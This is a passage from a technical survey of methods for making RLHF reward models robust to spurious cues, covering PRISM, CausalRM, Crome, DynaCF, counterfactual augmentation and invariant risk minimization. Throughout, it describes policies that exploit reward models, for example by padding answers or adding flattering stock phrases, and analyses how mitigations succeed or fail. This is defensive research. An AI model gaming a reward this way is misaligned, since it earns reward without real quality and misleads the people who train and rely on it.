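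The penalty can also remove real quality. If long answers in the data are better on average, forcing both bins to have the same rewards hides that fact. A conditional version compares the bins separately among chosen and among rejected responses, so long answers can still score higher overall if people choose them more often. (The next section covers penalties that compare whole training environments.)

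These experiments used PPO to train policies on the reward. In the flattery test, the phrase "Yes, you are right." opened 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones. The table shows the share of test prompts for which all 50 sampled answers contained the phrase.

| Reward model | Prompts where every answer used the phrase |
|---|---|
| Standard | 92.7% |
| Independence penalty | 62.6% |
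| Conditional independence penalty | 19.8% |

The user always suggests the correct answer in these prompts, so the phrase is true. The experiment shows that the penalty can suppress a stock phrase, but not whether the policy would correct a user who was wrong.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained policies to classify reviews in data where every positive review mentioned one concept, such as food. On restaurant reviews, the conditional penalty cut the bias and raised accuracy above 97%. On film reviews, it usually reduced the bias too, but accuracy fell from about 74% to about 59%, whereas the plain penalty raised accuracy to 88%. The researchers leave the reason for this difference to future work, so a designer would have to try both versions.

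### Whether lengthening a text is a group action

In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) present PRISM, which approaches the same problem in terms of symmetry. They treat changes such as lengthening a response or making its tone more positive as elements of a "compact and unitary group", and require the reward to be invariant under them.

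Edits to prose rarely have the exact inverse that a group requires. For example, "Yeast gives off carbon dioxide, which the dough traps" and "Yeast ferments the sugar in the flour" could both be shortened to "Because of the yeast", and an editor couldn't tell from the short version which sentence to restore. Adding a fixed filler sentence is reversible, but its inverse is undefined for a text that doesn't contain the filler. Adding it repeatedly also produces texts of unlimited length, which a compact group rules out. The theory needs a compact group because it has to average evenly over all the group's elements. PRISM's mathematics therefore fits rotations of points on a sphere better than edits to prose.

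In practice, the method doesn't transform any text. It measures cues in each response: its length, the variety of its vocabulary, and ratings by GPT-4o for attributes such as sycophancy. It then changes the Bradley-Terry loss in two ways:

- It demands a slightly larger margin when the two responses have similar cues.
- It penalizes the squared correlation between the reward and each cue within a training batch.

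The margin term's coefficient never exceeds 0.1, so the term can increase a pair's influence on training by at most about 11%. The correlation penalty probably has a larger effect, but zero correlation does not guarantee invariance. A reward that favours medium-length answers over both short and long ones can have no correlation with length. GPT-4o also rates helpfulness, and if the penalty covers that rating, it discourages correlation with something the reward is supposed to measure.

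PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for a standard reward model with the same 8-billion-parameter Llama base. On RM-Bench, its rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, but its accuracy on the hard pairs was 46.9%, still below chance. Near-zero correlation with the measured cues was evidently not enough to make the model prefer correct answers over polished ones.

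Ye and colleagues also used the reward model to label pairs of sampled responses, then trained a policy on those labels with direct preference optimization (DPO). This policy had a higher win rate against GPT-4 than policies trained with any of three other reward models, and its responses were of moderate length. DPO is a milder test than PPO here because the responses came from the starting model, so training could not search for new ones that the reward model would score too highly.

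### Separating causal from non-causal features

All the methods so far need someone, or a language model, to name either the cues or the attributes that matter. CausalRM tries to separate them without a list. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, split the reward model's internal representation of a response into a causal part and a non-causal part, and compute the reward from the causal part alone. Training combines four pressures:

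- The causal part must predict people's choices.
- A penalty limits how much information each part can hold.
- The two parts together must allow a decoder to reconstruct the original representation.
- A second network tries to predict people's choices from the non-causal part, and training adjusts that part to make it fail.

However, length also predicts people's choices, so the first pressure rewards the model for keeping length in the causal part, and the last pushes it out of the non-causal part. Only the limit on information works against this, and it removes the information least useful for prediction, which may not be the spurious information. Lamparth and colleagues argue more generally that identifying causes would require assumptions that preference data can't support.

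CausalRM nevertheless did well in tests. Yang and colleagues added the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. On test data where the opening did not help predict which response was chosen, a standard reward model trained this way was 11.4 points less accurate than one trained on clean data, while CausalRM lost only 1.7 points. Its average reward also hardly varied with the length of mathematics solutions.

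Policies trained on the reward with PPO also improved. On the two main mathematics sets, the policy trained with CausalRM gave the right final answer 74.0% of the time, compared with 67.8% for a standard reward model and 72.5% for GoalRM, the best alternative. This is strong evidence because the test checked answers against known solutions, so persuasive wrong answers did not count as correct. In dialogue, another language model rated the CausalRM policy better than the standard one in 54.8% of comparisons and worse in 12.1%, with the rest tied.

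### Benchmark gains and policy gains

The table compares each method with a standard reward model. The figures come from different models and datasets, so they can't rank the methods.

| Method | Accuracy of the reward model | Policies trained on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Crome | RewardBench: 81.2% to 87.8% | Not tested |
| DynaCF | RM-Bench: 69.0% to 73.1% | Not tested |
| Causal reward modelling | Not reported | Stock phrase in every answer: 92.7% to 19.8% of prompts |
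| PRISM | RewardBench: 84.7% to 87.8% | Higher win rate after DPO |
| CausalRM | Mathematics pairs: 67.9% to 70.1% | Right final answers: 67.8% to 74.0% |

A benchmark tests a reward model on a fixed set of responses, so it can miss errors on other responses that a policy produces during training. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, InfoRM, an earlier method that compresses the reward model's representation, correctly ranked 82.5% of pairs from unfamiliar mathematics sets, close to the standard model's 83.0%. But the policy trained with InfoRM correctly answered only 49.9% of the problems in those sets, compared with 83.1% for the policy trained with the standard model. The benchmark gains for Crome and DynaCF are therefore weak evidence about what a policy would learn from either method.

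### When edits miss a feature that matters

Edits can make a model worse if they change only some of the features that matter. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, studied classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The two children are eating something" follows from a picture caption about two children eating pizza. An editor can make the sentence false by changing "eating" to "drinking". If every edit changes the verb, a classifier learns to rely on the verb and may miss an edit that changes "two" to "three".

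Their linear model, adapted here to judging answers, shows why. Suppose each answer is good (+1) or bad (−1) with equal probability and has three measured features. Clarity averages 0.6 in good answers and −0.6 in bad ones, accuracy averages ±0.8, and length averages ±1. Each feature also has independent noise with variance 1. Clarity and accuracy are real signs of quality, but length only happens to correlate with it in this data.

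Least-squares regression without edits gives each feature a weight equal to its mean divided by one plus the sum of the squared means. The squared means sum to 0.36 + 0.64 + 1 = 2, so the weights are 0.20, 0.27 and 0.33, the largest being for length.

Now an editor turns good answers into bad ones, and bad into good, by changing only their clarity. A long, accurate, clear answer becomes a long, accurate, unclear one with the opposite label. In the combined data, accurate answers are labeled good and bad equally often, and so are long ones. The regression therefore gives accuracy and length a weight of 0, and clarity a weight of 0.6 / (1 + 0.36) = 0.44.

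The last two columns show how often each model classifies new answers correctly when length is unrelated to quality and when good answers tend to be shorter.

| Training data | Clarity | Accuracy | Length | Length unrelated | Good answers shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 76% | 50% |
| Edits to clarity only | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| Edits to clarity and accuracy | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 84% | 84% |

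The incomplete edits remove the length bias, but when length is unrelated to quality, the model does worse than with no edits. By Joshi and He's measure, the average squared distance from the ideal model's predictions, its error rises from 0.167 to 0.235. When the squared means of the two real features add up to 1, incomplete edits do harm whenever the edited feature's squared mean is below 0.5. (The published cut-off is 0.767, but the proof leaves out the covariance between the edited and unedited real features.) Incomplete edits still help if the cue reverses, as the last column shows. A policy trained on the clarity-only reward would have no incentive to pad its answers or to make them accurate.

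Joshi and He found the same pattern in real data. They trained classifiers on 1,400 examples, half of them edited by inserting words, and compared them with classifiers trained on 1,400 ordinary examples. The classifiers trained on edits were more accurate on tests that also inserted words (79.3% versus 74.9%), but less accurate on tests that replaced words (67.8% versus 75.2%) or changed a negation (55.0% versus 69.3%). On a different dataset, using more kinds of edit improved accuracy even though the total number of examples stayed fixed, which suggests that the variety of edits matters more than the number of examples.

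The argument applies only partly to pairwise reward models. When Crome compares an answer with a copy that differs only in clarity, accuracy is the same on both sides and cancels out of the margin, so training on the pair does not directly lower the weight on accuracy. It does raise the weight on clarity, which then explains more of the original preferences and leaves less for accuracy to explain. The effect on the accuracy weight is therefore indirect and probably weaker.

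Crome's tie labels are a more direct risk, because some qualities matter whatever the question. If one answer contains an insult and the other doesn't, the two still get a tie label under an unrelated question, which trains the model to treat insults as irrelevant. Crome's large gains on safety questions suggest that this did little damage overall, but leaving such pairs out would be safer.

### Edits that change more than intended

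A language model asked to change one attribute often changes others. Srivastava and colleagues tried creating ties by paraphrasing an answer, but warn that a paraphrase can accidentally alter the answer's quality. The tie label then trains the reward model to ignore a real difference. To avoid this, they pair both answers with an unrelated question, which leaves the answers unchanged. This method produced the best results on RewardBench. On reWordBench, however, the best ties came from rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping its own style.

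The quality pairs still depend on rewriting, and Srivastava and colleagues accept that imperfect rewrites add noise, but systematic errors are worse. In Joshi and He's data, people often made a sentence false by inserting "not", and classifiers trained on the edits relied more on negation words. On a test where those words were misleading, these classifiers were 49.6% accurate, compared with 57.5% for classifiers trained on ordinary examples. A language model that worsens answers may also introduce telltale wording. Using both improved and worsened answers helps, because edited text then appears among both the preferred and the rejected answers.

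DynaCF avoids free rewriting by a language model. Its rules accept an edited response only if it keeps at least 55% of the original's words or word fragments (85% for mathematics and 75% for code). Edits to mathematics and code must also keep every number. These checks take little computation, but they can miss changes in meaning. For example, deleting "not" from a safety warning would keep nearly all the words but reverse the advice.

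The method's better protection against faulty edits is that it never uses edited responses as training examples. A faulty edit can lower the weight of a good pair, but it can't directly train the model on a wrong preference. When Liu and colleagues added the edited pairs to the training loss, average accuracy across three benchmarks fell from 74.9% to between 73.8% and 74.4%, depending on the weight given to those pairs.

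An accurate edit can also change an attribute that matters for some prompts. For example, a patient's sex is irrelevant to booking an appointment but may affect a diagnosis. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) labels each pair of prompts by whether the demographic difference should affect the answer, and enforces consistency only where it should not.

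### Cues nobody listed

Removing one cue can increase reliance on another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for length from the reward. Responses became shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence, and the model answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and factual accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

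They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish removing a bias from moving it to another cue, even if the true quality of every response is known. They surveyed 30 published mitigation methods and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias.

DynaCF only partly solves this problem. It recomputes sensitivity throughout training, so it can catch a reward model that stops relying on length and starts relying on formatting. But its rules cover only a few kinds of presentation, and a pair with no valid edit keeps its full weight. DynaCF would therefore miss a cue outside those rules, such as a false citation.

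Crome's approach is broader because it lists only the attributes that matter, not the cues. Labeling two answers as tied covers every difference between them, including differences nobody has thought of. Srivastava and colleagues still consider entirely new kinds of cue an open question.

The experiment on Crome that comes closest to testing rare cues used each reward model to pick the best of N responses, and GPT-4 compared the picks. A larger N gives unusual responses more chances to appear. Crome's lead over the standard reward model grew from 14 percentage points at N = 4 to 23 at N = 32, but mainly because there were fewer ties. Among comparisons with a winner, Crome won about two thirds at every N, so its advantage held under stronger selection but did not grow. Choosing among 32 responses also applies far less optimization pressure than a full training run.

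## Invariance penalties when no transformation is known

Even when nobody can name the cues a reward should ignore or the attributes it should measure, the designer may have data from several environments, such as preference labels from different groups of people. A cue that predicts good answers strongly in one environment and weakly in another is probably spurious. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) trains a predictor to ignore such cues. Arjovsky and colleagues designed it to discover unknown invariances, whereas data augmentation and equivariant architectures enforce known ones.

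### The objective and the penalty

Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from camels. Cows stand on green pasture in 80% of the cow pictures from one country and in 90% of those from another. If the developer shuffles the two sets together, which is common practice, the classifier has no way to learn that the link between cows and grass varies. IRM keeps the sets apart. It splits the predictor into a representation Φ, which extracts features from the input, and a classifier w, which turns those features into a prediction. The objective is

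minimize Σ R^e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, where w must be the best classifier on top of Φ in every environment e.

R^e is the average loss in environment e, and the sum covers all the training environments. If Φ keeps the grass, the best classifier relies on it more in the second country than in the first. No single w is then best in both, so Φ has to discard the grass.

This problem has two levels, because checking a single Φ means finding the best classifier for each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ output the prediction itself and minimizes

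Σ [R^e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R^e(w × Φ) at w = 1)²],

where w is now just a number. The slope is zero when scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in that environment. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training on the pooled data.

### Coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the penalty on images of handwritten digits. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, but they flipped a random 25% of the labels, so the digit's shape predicts the label 75% of the time. Each digit is red or green, and the colour matches the label 80% of the time in the first training environment, 90% in the second and 10% in the test environment.

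In a simplified version, the label, shape and colour are each −1 or +1, and the loss is half the squared error. A rule that predicts c times one cue has slope c(c − m), where m is the average of cue × label. For colour, m is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second, while for shape it is 0.5 in both.

| Rule | Loss, first environment | Loss, second environment | Slopes | Loss, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
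| 0.7 × colour | 0.325 | 0.185 | +0.07 and −0.07 | 1.305 |
| 0.5 × shape | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 and 0 | 0.375 |

Ordinary training favours the colour rule, which has a total loss of 0.51, against 0.75 for the shape rule. The penalty adds λ × 0.0098 to the colour rule's loss and nothing to the shape rule's, so the shape rule has the lower loss once λ exceeds about 25.

Training for the worst environment would not help here, because predicting from colour gives the lower loss in both environments. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) supports this on a similar digit task, where it estimates the worst-case risk at about 0.95 for ordinary training, 0.90 for training on the worst environment and 0.65 for IRM.

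The table gives the accuracy of the networks that Arjovsky and colleagues trained, in percent.

| Training | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary, on images without colour | 73.5 | 73.0 |

IRM came within about six points of a network that could not see the colour. But Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the comparison favoured IRM, because Arjovsky and colleagues had picked its settings, including λ, partly by accuracy in the test environment. When Kamath and colleagues reran the task with random settings, IRM still had a clearly lower test loss than ordinary training. However, choosing a run by its score on the training environments would have given a predictor notably worse than one that always outputs 0.

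### Shortcuts in text

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent evidence for IRM on language. They added shortcuts to book reviews, news articles and film descriptions, varied each shortcut's strength between two training environments, and reversed it in the test data. On this reversed data, IRM beat ordinary training in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. On data like the training data, it was 2.2 to 11.7 points worse because it did not use a shortcut that still worked there.

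They also used short biographies in which gender predicts profession. When the gender pattern reversed, IRM raised average accuracy across ten pairs of professions from 43% to 79%. For attorneys and paralegals, however, it reached only 47%, below chance.

Another experiment added actors' names to film reviews, with Morgan Freeman usually in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. With λ = 100, accuracy on reviews with a misleading name rose from 57% to 67%, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 76% to 72%. With λ = 10, overall accuracy was slightly better than with ordinary training, but misleading names lowered accuracy almost as much as before. A reward designer who picked λ by overall accuracy would choose 10, and a policy could still exploit most of the shortcut.

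In these experiments, the researchers knew the shortcut and built environments in which its strength differed. Someone who knows the shortcut could also rebalance the data so that it no longer predicts the label. IRM is more useful when the environments happen to differ in a shortcut nobody has identified, but the experiments don't test that case. The researchers also trained only one layer on top of a fixed language encoder, so the gains may not carry over to a model whose encoder is trained too.

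### Rewards inferred from several experts

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations of a task. If the demonstrations come from several experts, the inferred reward can reflect one expert's habits as well as their shared goal. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, treat each expert as an environment and add the IRM penalty.

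In the simplest version of the method, a trajectory's probability rises exponentially with its reward. The penalty for an expert is then the squared distance between the average features of that expert's trajectories and the average features of the trajectories the reward predicts. A reward that fits one expert's route but not another's receives a large penalty.

They first tried this on a grid where experts walked from one corner to the opposite one by three routes, with most demonstrations on one route. The inferred reward overfitted to the demonstrated paths without the penalty, but reflected the different routes when the penalty was added. On a second grid, where five groups of experts all moved towards the right, the penalized reward recovered this shared direction.

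The larger experiments used simulated walking robots, with ten demonstrations per task from trained policies that had random noise added to some of their actions. A discriminator network learned to distinguish the demonstrations from a policy's behaviour, and its output became the reward. Ovinnikov and colleagues then changed the robot's body mass, trained a new policy from scratch on the learned reward and measured the true reward it earned. The table shows averages over five training runs with AIRL, one of three reward-learning algorithms they tried. The smoothness penalty is a standard alternative that stops the reward from changing too sharply.

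| Robot | Expert | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,168 | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker2D | 3,565 | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 3,120 | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,341 | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,774 | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

Across the three algorithms and five robots, the invariance penalty did better than no penalty in all 15 comparisons and better than the smoothness penalty in 14. But on three of the five robots above, the smoothness penalty gave most of the same gain, so any reasonable restraint on the reward may provide much of the benefit. The results also vary widely between runs, with a standard deviation on Ant of 935 for the invariance penalty and 1,583 for the smoothness penalty.

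Choosing λ is again a problem. Ovinnikov and colleagues chose it separately for each robot and reported the best-performing values. They searched four non-zero strengths of the invariance penalty but only two of the smoothness penalty. A designer who is trying to learn the reward can't use the true reward to choose λ. Ovinnikov and colleagues name the lack of an automatic way to set λ as the method's main limitation.

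### Preference models and RLVR

As of December 2026, no published experiments seem to add the IRM penalty to a preference reward model or to RLVR. Some related methods have the same aim but use other means. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) tries to separate the hidden variables behind people's preferences from those that carry bias, and trains the reward model only on the unbiased ones. Yang and colleagues' CausalRM makes a similar split without using environments.

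The most similar method is DIAL, from *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025). It learns from labelled preferences in one domain and unlabelled text in another. In one test, the reward model had to pick the odd one out among five foods. In the labelled data, the other four always came from the same category, such as fruit, so picking the item that wasn't a fruit always gave the right answer. When the category changed, a reward model trained only on the labelled data often did no better than guessing, while DIAL learned the intended rule. However, DIAL needs examples from the new domain, and IRM is meant for cases where none are available.

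### Two spurious features, two environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyzed when IRM's original objective succeeds, assuming unlimited data from each environment. In their model, each feature is normally distributed given the label, with opposite means for the two labels. The means of the invariant features are the same in every environment, while those of the spurious features vary. For linear representations, they proved that IRM's optimum is the invariant predictor if and only if there are more environments than spurious features, barring coincidences in the means.

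In this example, a reward model scores an answer using three features: accuracy, length and confidence. Good and bad answers are equally common, and each feature has independent noise with variance 1. The table gives the feature averages for good answers, and bad answers have the same averages with the opposite sign.

| Environment | Accuracy | Length | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
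| Second | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| New | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |

Length and confidence both vary between the two training environments, so IRM ought to drop them. But their sum averages 1.5 in both. If Φ outputs accuracy and this sum, the best classifier in each environment uses the same score,

2 × accuracy + 1.5 × (length + confidence),

and calls an answer good when the score is positive. This predictor satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower loss than one that uses accuracy alone, so IRM prefers it.

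| Predictor | Both training environments | New environment |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 84% | 84% |
| Length + confidence | 86% | 14% |
| All three, as IRM prefers | 93% | 47% |

The second row illustrates another of their theorems, that a predictor using only spurious features can satisfy the constraint and still beat the invariant predictor in training. If both environments supply the same amount of data, ordinary training on the pooled data gets exactly the same score as IRM.

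A third training environment would fix this example. Suppose good answers there average 1 for length and −0.5 for confidence. The sum then averages 0.5 in that environment instead of 1.5, and no other weighting of the two features has the same average in all three environments, so IRM has to drop both. In general, each new environment removes one such combination. Real answers differ in dozens of cues, so removing every combination would take dozens of environments, which few preference datasets have.

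More environments may not be enough if Φ is nonlinear, as it is in a neural network. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features on inputs near the training data and all the features elsewhere. Its penalty is tiny because it uses the spurious features on very few training inputs. With 100 spurious features, one version differs from the invariant predictor on at most about four training inputs in a million. In an environment far enough from the training ones, its predictions match those of an ordinarily trained predictor on nearly every input, and if the spurious correlations reverse strongly enough, it is wrong more than 97% of the time. The proof shows that such a predictor exists but does not show that training would find it.

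### When the practical penalty picks the wrong predictor

Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear example fails because it has too few environments. Kamath and colleagues found a failure that more environments don't fix, even with unlimited data and exact optimization. This failure comes from replacing the classifier with a single number.

Their problem reduces the coloured digits to two bits, X₁ for shape and X₂ for colour. The label and both bits are −1 or +1. X₁ differs from the label 10% of the time in every environment, and X₂ differs from it with probability β, which is 0.2 in one training environment and 0.25 in the other. Let a be the prediction when both bits are +1, and b the prediction when X₁ is +1 and X₂ is −1. By symmetry, the other two predictions are −a and −b. With squared loss, the slope in the penalty is zero when

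(0.9 − 0.8β)a² + (0.1 + 0.8β)b² = (0.9 − β)a + (β − 0.1)b.

Both sides are linear in β, so a pair (a, b) that satisfies the equation for two values of β satisfies it for all of them. That is why more environments don't help. There are four solutions:

- a = b = 0, which ignores both bits;
- a = b = 0.8, which uses only X₁ and is the truly invariant predictor;
- a = 0.96 and b = 0.29, which uses both bits;
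- a = 0.29 and b = 0.96, which uses X₂ in reverse.

The table compares three predictors in training and in a test environment with β = 0.9. "IRMv1" means the limit of a very strong penalty.

| Predictor | a | b | Loss, β = 0.2 | Loss, β = 0.25 | Loss, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Original IRM objective | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
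| IRMv1 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 chooses the solution with the lowest training loss, and does worse at test time than ordinary training. In the first training environment, the ideal predictions are 0.95 when the bits agree and 0.38 when they disagree, so this solution is slightly too high in the first case and too low in the second. The two errors cancel in the slope because scaling both predictions by one number can't correct both. The original objective allows any classifier on top of Φ, so it would detect the errors.

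All three predictors give the same yes-or-no answers, since their sign depends only on X₁. The difference between them might not matter much for a classifier, but the size of the score matters in a reward. If a policy's answer already has X₁ = +1, switching X₂ to +1 raises its reward by 0.49 with the predictor from ordinary training, 0.66 with the one from IRMv1 and 0 with the one from the original objective. The IRMv1 penalty would therefore increase the incentive to use this shortcut.

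The failure depends on the average value of β, and IRMv1 picks the right solution if that average lies between 0.29 and 0.71. When Kamath and colleagues trained ordinary networks on coloured digits with the harmful values of β, IRMv1 did about as badly as ordinary training rather than worse, probably because real training doesn't reach the exact optimum.

Sampling noise can also make IRM fail. In a three-environment version where IRM works, changing each bit's error rate by half a percentage point or less left 0 as the solution under an infinitely strong penalty. A finite λ is less sensitive to such changes, but Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it.

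### Benchmarks against ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared 14 algorithms on seven benchmarks that test a classifier in an environment absent from its training data. No algorithm beat carefully tuned ordinary training by more than one point. Later papers reprint comparisons of IRM with ordinary training. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists 83.5% for IRM and 85.5% for ordinary training on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. On VLCS, which combines four photo collections, it lists 78.5% for IRM and 77.5% for ordinary training. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) lists 33.9% for IRM and 44.0% for ordinary training on the larger DomainNet, though the two figures may come from separate experiments. *ERM++* (2023) improved ordinary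 training by more than 5% just by tuning details such as its length and starting weights, and outperformed all the specialized methods on the same benchmarks.

These results may partly reflect the choice of benchmarks. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, point out that a single classifier works well in every environment of the usual image benchmarks, so there are few ways for ordinary training to fail. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* goes further and argues that ordinary training does best because spurious correlations don't shift harmfully in the test environments. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, show that a good average can hide groups of examples on which the shortcut hurts performance.

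Minimising average error can also select the wrong rule. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) compares a rule that errs 30% of the time in every environment with one that never errs in half the environments but errs 50% of the time in the rest. Ordinary training picks the second rule because its average error is lower, at 25%. For a reward, the first may be safer because its error rate is no higher than 30% in any environment.

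Grunenwald and colleagues' gains are consistent with this, since their test data reversed the shortcut. A policy that exploits a reward can cause the same kind of reversal, so a reward designer can't dismiss IRM on the benchmark results alone. But IRM still has to outperform tuned ordinary training.

### What could count as an environment

At the end of their paper, Arjovsky and colleagues suggest treating reinforcement learning episodes as environments. Language model training has several other candidates.

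| Environment | What may vary | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Task source | How well length, topic or format predicts a right answer | The sources differ too little |
| Verifier version | Tricks that only one version accepts | Both versions share a flaw |
| Prompt template | Habits tied to the wording | The shortcut works equally well under every template |
| Group of annotators | Taste for length, flattery or confidence | The groups really want different things |
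| Training checkpoint | Cues the policy has begun to exploit | New answers need trusted labels |

Environments are useful when the strength of the shortcut varies between them but the real relationship stays the same. Two random halves of a dataset don't work, because every correlation is the same in both. Splitting on an arbitrary variable can be worse, since it may create spurious correlations or destroy the real one. For example, if a designer put accepted answers in one environment and rejected answers in another, no feature could predict acceptance in the same way in both.

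Natural divisions of the data often differ too little for IRM to help. Grunenwald and colleagues review earlier work in which IRM brought limited benefit when the environments were genres of text, and did better when researchers built environments to differ in a known bias. Task sources could easily have the same weakness. One simple check is to train an ordinary predictor on each source and test it on the others. If accuracy barely drops, the sources may be too similar for IRM to be useful.

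Verifier versions are more promising, because a patch often closes a particular loophole. Suppose an old version accepts programs that look up stored outputs and a new version rejects them. Looking up outputs then predicts the reward in only one environment, while a real solution passes in both. If the new version is better in every way, the designer should use it. IRM is worth considering when each version has its own flaws. But if one version rejects correct answers in an unusual format, the penalty could keep the reward model from rewarding those answers.

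Prompt templates rarely need IRM, since the designer already knows the transformation and can reward the model's answers to several versions directly.

IRM treats any relationship that varies between environments as spurious, but when the environments are annotator groups, the variation can reflect legitimate differences in preference. Suppose half the annotators prefer the shorter of two equally good answers 80% of the time, and the other half prefer the longer one 80% of the time. An invariant reward has to ignore length and is right on 50% of these pairs, whereas a reward model given the group as input is right on 80%. Zhu and colleagues prove that a predictor without information about the environment is suboptimal when the best classifier varies substantially between environments, and they recommend giving it a description of the environment. Ovinnikov and colleagues avoid the problem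 by assuming that all their experts share one true goal.

### When the policy produces the data

In prediction, the environments exist before training, but in reinforcement learning the policy changes the data as it learns. Suppose 20% of a model's answers contain the phrase "I have checked this". These answers are right 80% of the time and the others 50%, so 56% of all answers are right. A reward model trained on this data favours the phrase. The policy then learns to add it to every answer without changing anything else, so answers with the phrase are now right only 56% of the time.

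The answers from before and after training form two environments in which the phrase is related differently to correctness. If the designer pools them in equal numbers and retrains the reward model, answers with the phrase are right 60% of the time and answers without it 50%. The phrase's advantage falls from 30 points to 10, but the policy still gains by using it. IRM would do better in principle, because a predictor that uses the phrase can't be best in both environments. A predictor that ignores the phrase predicts a 56% chance of being right in both.

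This works only if the designer has trusted labels for the new answers, since the old reward model would keep rewarding the phrase. It also helps if the proportion of correct answers stays the same, as it does here. When a policy really improves, that proportion rises, and even the relationship between a good feature and correctness can shift. Grunenwald and colleagues kept the proportions equal in their environments, and a designer could do the same by resampling the answers.

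Removing a cue only partly also does more harm in reinforcement learning. In a linear example from Arjovsky and colleagues, environments can set the spurious variable to any value, so only a predictor that gives it no weight has a bounded error. A policy can learn to push a cue to extreme values, and a small remaining weight on the cue may be enough to cause this. Rosenfeld and colleagues' nonlinear predictor also stops being invariant on unusual answers.

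A designer might instead apply the penalty to the policy, replacing the loss with the negative of the expected reward in each environment. This has a flaw. Suppose the policy uses a shortcut with probability p and a real solution otherwise. Multiplying the policy's scores (the numbers it converts into probabilities) by w changes the expected reward at w = 1 at the rate

p(1 − p) × log(p / (1 − p)) × (reward for the shortcut − reward for the real solution).

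As p rises from 0.9 to 0.999, the product of the first two factors falls from 0.198 to 0.007, so the squared penalty shrinks by a factor of about 800. A policy can therefore avoid the penalty by committing fully to the shortcut.

Ovinnikov and colleagues also found that the penalty helped when they trained a new policy on a finished reward, but had no significant effect on the policy's performance when they trained the reward and policy together. This suggests keeping the reward fixed while the policy trains. A designer who wants to try IRM could train a reward model, train a policy on it, then label a sample of the policy's answers and retrain the reward model with them as a new environment. Comparing it with an ordinary reward model retrained on the same pooled labels would show whether the penalty adds anything.

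## Symmetries in control tasks and cooperative games

Invariance penalties suit designers who don't know which changes a solution should withstand. In many control tasks, such as balancing a pole or walking, the machine's geometry determines the symmetry exactly, and designers usually build it into the policy rather than the reward. In cooperative games, researchers have built the symmetry into the training objective, which removes conventions that work only between partners who trained together.

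### The mirrored cart-pole

In the cart-pole task, a cart moves left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. The state consists of the cart's position, the pole's angle and the velocity of each. Mirroring the task reverses the sign of all four values and swaps left and right pushes. So if pushing right saves a pole that is falling right, pushing left saves it in the mirrored state.

This makes the cart-pole a group-invariant Markov decision process. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward R(s, a), the probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching each next state, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. It is group-invariant if transforming the state and the action together changes neither the reward nor the dynamics:

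R(gs, ga) = R(s, a) and P(gs′ | gs, ga) = P(s′ | s, a) for every g in the group.

Both the state and the action have to be mirrored. Mirroring only the state would mean pushing right when the pole falls left, which makes it fall faster.

In such a process, an action and its mirror image have the same long-term value. In *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020) use an older result to show that at least one optimal policy is equivariant. They merge every state and action with its mirror images, solve the smaller process, and copy the solution back to the full one. If the symmetry is exact, a designer can therefore consider only equivariant policies without losing any reward.

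### Networks, mirrored data and penalties

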